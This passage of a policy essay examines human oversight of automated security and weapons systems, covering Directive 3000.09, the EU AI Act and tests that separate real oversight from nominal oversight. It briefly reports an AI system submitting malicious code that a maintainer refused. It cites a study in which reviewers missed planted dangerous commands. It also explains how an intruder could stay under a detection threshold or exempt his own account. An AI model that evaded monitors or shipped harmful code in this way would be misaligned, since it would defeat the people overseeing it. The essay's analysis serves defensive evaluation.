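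Joint work spreads a decision over several contributors, so the more freely people and software exchange findings, the harder it is to name who decided. In the Sol example, two machines were left after the analyst excluded the backup provider. Suppose a colleague approves isolating one of them, and that machine turns out to be harmless. The agents' match, the analyst's exclusion and the colleague's approval all contributed to the error, which might not have happened if any one of them had been missing.

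An approval design identifies one person as responsible for a decision, but this can be misleading. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the problem a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest a failure in an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, even if that person had little control. The Army board's recommendation to reprimand the Patriot tactical director fits this description. It concerned the seconds after launch, although commanders had chosen days earlier to leave the batteries in automatic mode.

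American officials disagree slightly about where responsibility lies. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official placed it with "the human operator and the chain of command". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable for the lawful use of AI. The memorandum's emphasis is fairer for supervised systems because it holds accountable the people who choose the oversight mode.

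Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, which puts their approval on record. But the Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against urgent or saturation attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people. This exemption apparently covers Patriot's automatic mode. The department must document why the exemption applies, but these weapons don't need the senior review, even though their operators have the least time to correct a mistake.

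A company could name one person to approve each drastic action and also log what everyone contributed, how long the approver had to decide and what was on the approver's screen. Joint work then loses some of the fluency that makes it useful. Analysts may stop entering half-formed guesses if an investigator might read them later.

The log also lets the company judge the original approver more fairly, by showing the same screen to other trained analysts for the same length of time. Safety investigators call this the substitution test. If most of the other analysts also approve the action, punishing the original approver won't prevent the next mistake.

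### Openness and exposure

The features that make a system observable and directable for its operator also help an intruder who steals her password. If he can read a rule that isolates a server after 10,000 file changes in half an hour, he can encrypt 9,000 files every half hour, or 432,000 a day, without triggering it. If he can also edit the rule, he can exempt the account he is using.

Theron and colleagues want their agents to hide from malware, which would otherwise find and disable them, but never to deceive their operators. An agent can meet both aims only while it can tell malware from its operators. The Department of Defense's directive similarly requires weapons to resist tampering and to be transparent to "relevant personnel", so meeting both requirements depends largely on who counts as relevant.

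A company can let people see the system's rules without letting them change them. It can also explain an individual action without revealing the general rule. For example, the message "20,000 files changed in half an hour" explains why a server was isolated but doesn't disclose the limit of 10,000. However, an intruder could still find the limit by trial and error, and an analyst who doesn't know it can't tell whether the server will be isolated again when she reconnects it.

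Requiring a second person to approve changes causes a similar delay. This makes sense for permanent exemptions, which can usually wait until morning. But if an urgent isolation had to wait, ransomware would encrypt another 4,000 files a minute. An intruder may want the payment server isolated, so the company has to accept either that delay or the risk that someone with one stolen password could take payments offline.

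### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Another article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 comes closest to requiring a human in the loop in its rule on remote biometric identification, which normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

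These duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Most of the security software in these cases will probably remain outside the Act's high-risk rules. The listed uses include safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies, but recital 55, an explanatory passage that precedes the Act's articles, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. AI that monitors water pressure at a waterworks can therefore count as high-risk, while AI that disconnects the plant's controllers during an attack does not. This exclusion is reasonable for a spam filter but much less so for software whose false alarm could stop the pumps. Recitals guide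 the interpretation of the articles but aren't binding by themselves, and the word "solely" leaves room for dispute over a product that detects both burst pipes and intruders. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

US Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although the official quoted by NOTUS claimed that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service (2026) equates the directive's category of autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop", and the military may field such weapons with senior approval.

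The standard is also vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that in 2016 American diplomats called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. Some weapons wait for an operator largely because the military chooses to use them that way. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, but its operator makes the final decision to strike. A change of policy could quickly put that operator on the loop instead.

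The latest public version of the directive still excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Congressional Research Service repeated the exclusion in March 2026. In June the White House ordered an update within 90 days, but as of early December no new text appeared to be public. Military cyber tools are subject to a number of other policies, according to an official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

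The White House memorandum also ordered a separate policy for AI in national security systems. It calls for such AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. This resembles a human-on-the-loop standard, but the definition sets no time limit for the correction to work. The memorandum is also meant to stop suppliers from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That protects the military from a supplier who switches its tools off, but it could also slow a supplier trying to withdraw a faulty update. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw one without such a condition.

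The coverage is therefore patchy:

| System | Article 14, from December 2027 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety component that monitors a European waterworks' pressure | Applies | Does not apply |
| AI used solely to defend that waterworks' network | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
| US Army missile battery with an automatic mode | Does not apply | Applies |
| US Army software agent that defends a network | Does not apply | Does not apply |
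| Armed CIA drone | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The last row reflects a complaint in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, that the directive binds only the Defense Department. It doesn't cover police or border agencies. Even within the department, a congressional watchdog reported in October that AI projects don't always closely follow its guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

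Neither text specifies whether an ordinary company's software may isolate a server without human approval, or how quickly someone must be able to reconnect it. Contracts, negligence law and data-protection rules may still apply when something goes wrong, but they mostly leave the oversight design to the company and its suppliers.

### Real and nominal oversight

A company can comply with a rule on human oversight by appointing an overseer who has no effect on the system's decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this is the usual result. He reads the vast majority of research as suggesting that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, and he argues that policies that assume otherwise create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable.

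Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of such language "humanwashing", after greenwashing. Some protections in the EU's data-protection law cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, so they see a legal incentive for companies to claim that a human took part. Britain's data regulator insists that the human's input be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues complain that companies and researchers rarely explain how they will achieve this.

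They also distinguish two meanings of "loop". Being kept in the loop means receiving information, whereas an engineer's control loop changes what a machine does next. An analyst who gets an email saying a server has been isolated but can't reconnect it is in the loop only in the first sense. Wilson and colleagues also deny that deployed decision systems contain any control loops, which is too sweeping for security software. When an analyst reconnects a server, the software observes the result and may isolate it again. This sometimes unwelcome cycle is a loop in the engineer's sense.

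The best reply to both papers is that oversight can work, and that an organisation can find out whether its own does. An open-source maintainer refused Mythos 5's malicious code, and AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Green is also writing about government decisions, where officials may never learn whether they judged someone correctly, whereas security staff often find out within minutes whether a server should have stayed connected. Green still leaves room for human oversight, but he wants agencies to produce evidence that it works, and to submit that evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

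Anthropic's planted-command study shows that a human reviewer may add little to a classifier. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and the testers missed 86.4%. If those misses were independent, using both would let through 9.5% of the commands, so the reviewer would stop only 1.5 more in every 100. A reviewer who caught 90% would reduce the misses to 1.1%, but both arrangements could be described as "human in the loop".

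Several inexpensive tests can tell them apart:

| Test | Sign of real oversight | Sign of nominal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a request unanswered | The system does what the written policy states | It acts anyway, or nobody knew what it would do |
| Plant wrong actions among the real ones | Reviewers stop most of them | Reviewers approve them like the rest |
| Time people on the slowest shift | They finish within the intervention window | They finish in time only on average |
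| Use the undo control on many machines | All the machines recover in time | It fails on the machines that need it most |
| Compare results with and without the reviewer | Fewer harmful errors | Only the name in the log differs |
| Follow up on people who refused an action | Managers accept justified delays | Refusing costs them a bonus or a good review |

Five planted wrong actions are enough to tell a good reviewer from a very poor one. A reviewer who stops 90% of wrong actions will catch at least four of the five about 92% of the time, while one who stops 14%, like the paid testers, will do so in about one test in 600. Five are too few to tell a good reviewer from an excellent one, and they don't test for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Someone outside the team responsible for the system should choose the planted actions, because the team may choose easy ones.

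Wilson and colleagues propose surveys of how often people override AI. An override rate is easier to collect than any of these results, but it can't replace them. Frequent overrides may be due to poor software or a poor reviewer, and rare ones may mean that both are good.

Comparing results with and without the reviewer is the hardest test to run, because no hospital should switch off human review of its drug-order server for an experiment. A hospital can instead replay last year's alarms to two groups of staff, one that doesn't see the software's recommendations and one that does, with a few of them deliberately wrong. If the second group follows the wrong recommendations, the hospital should not rely on its reviewers to catch the software's real mistakes.
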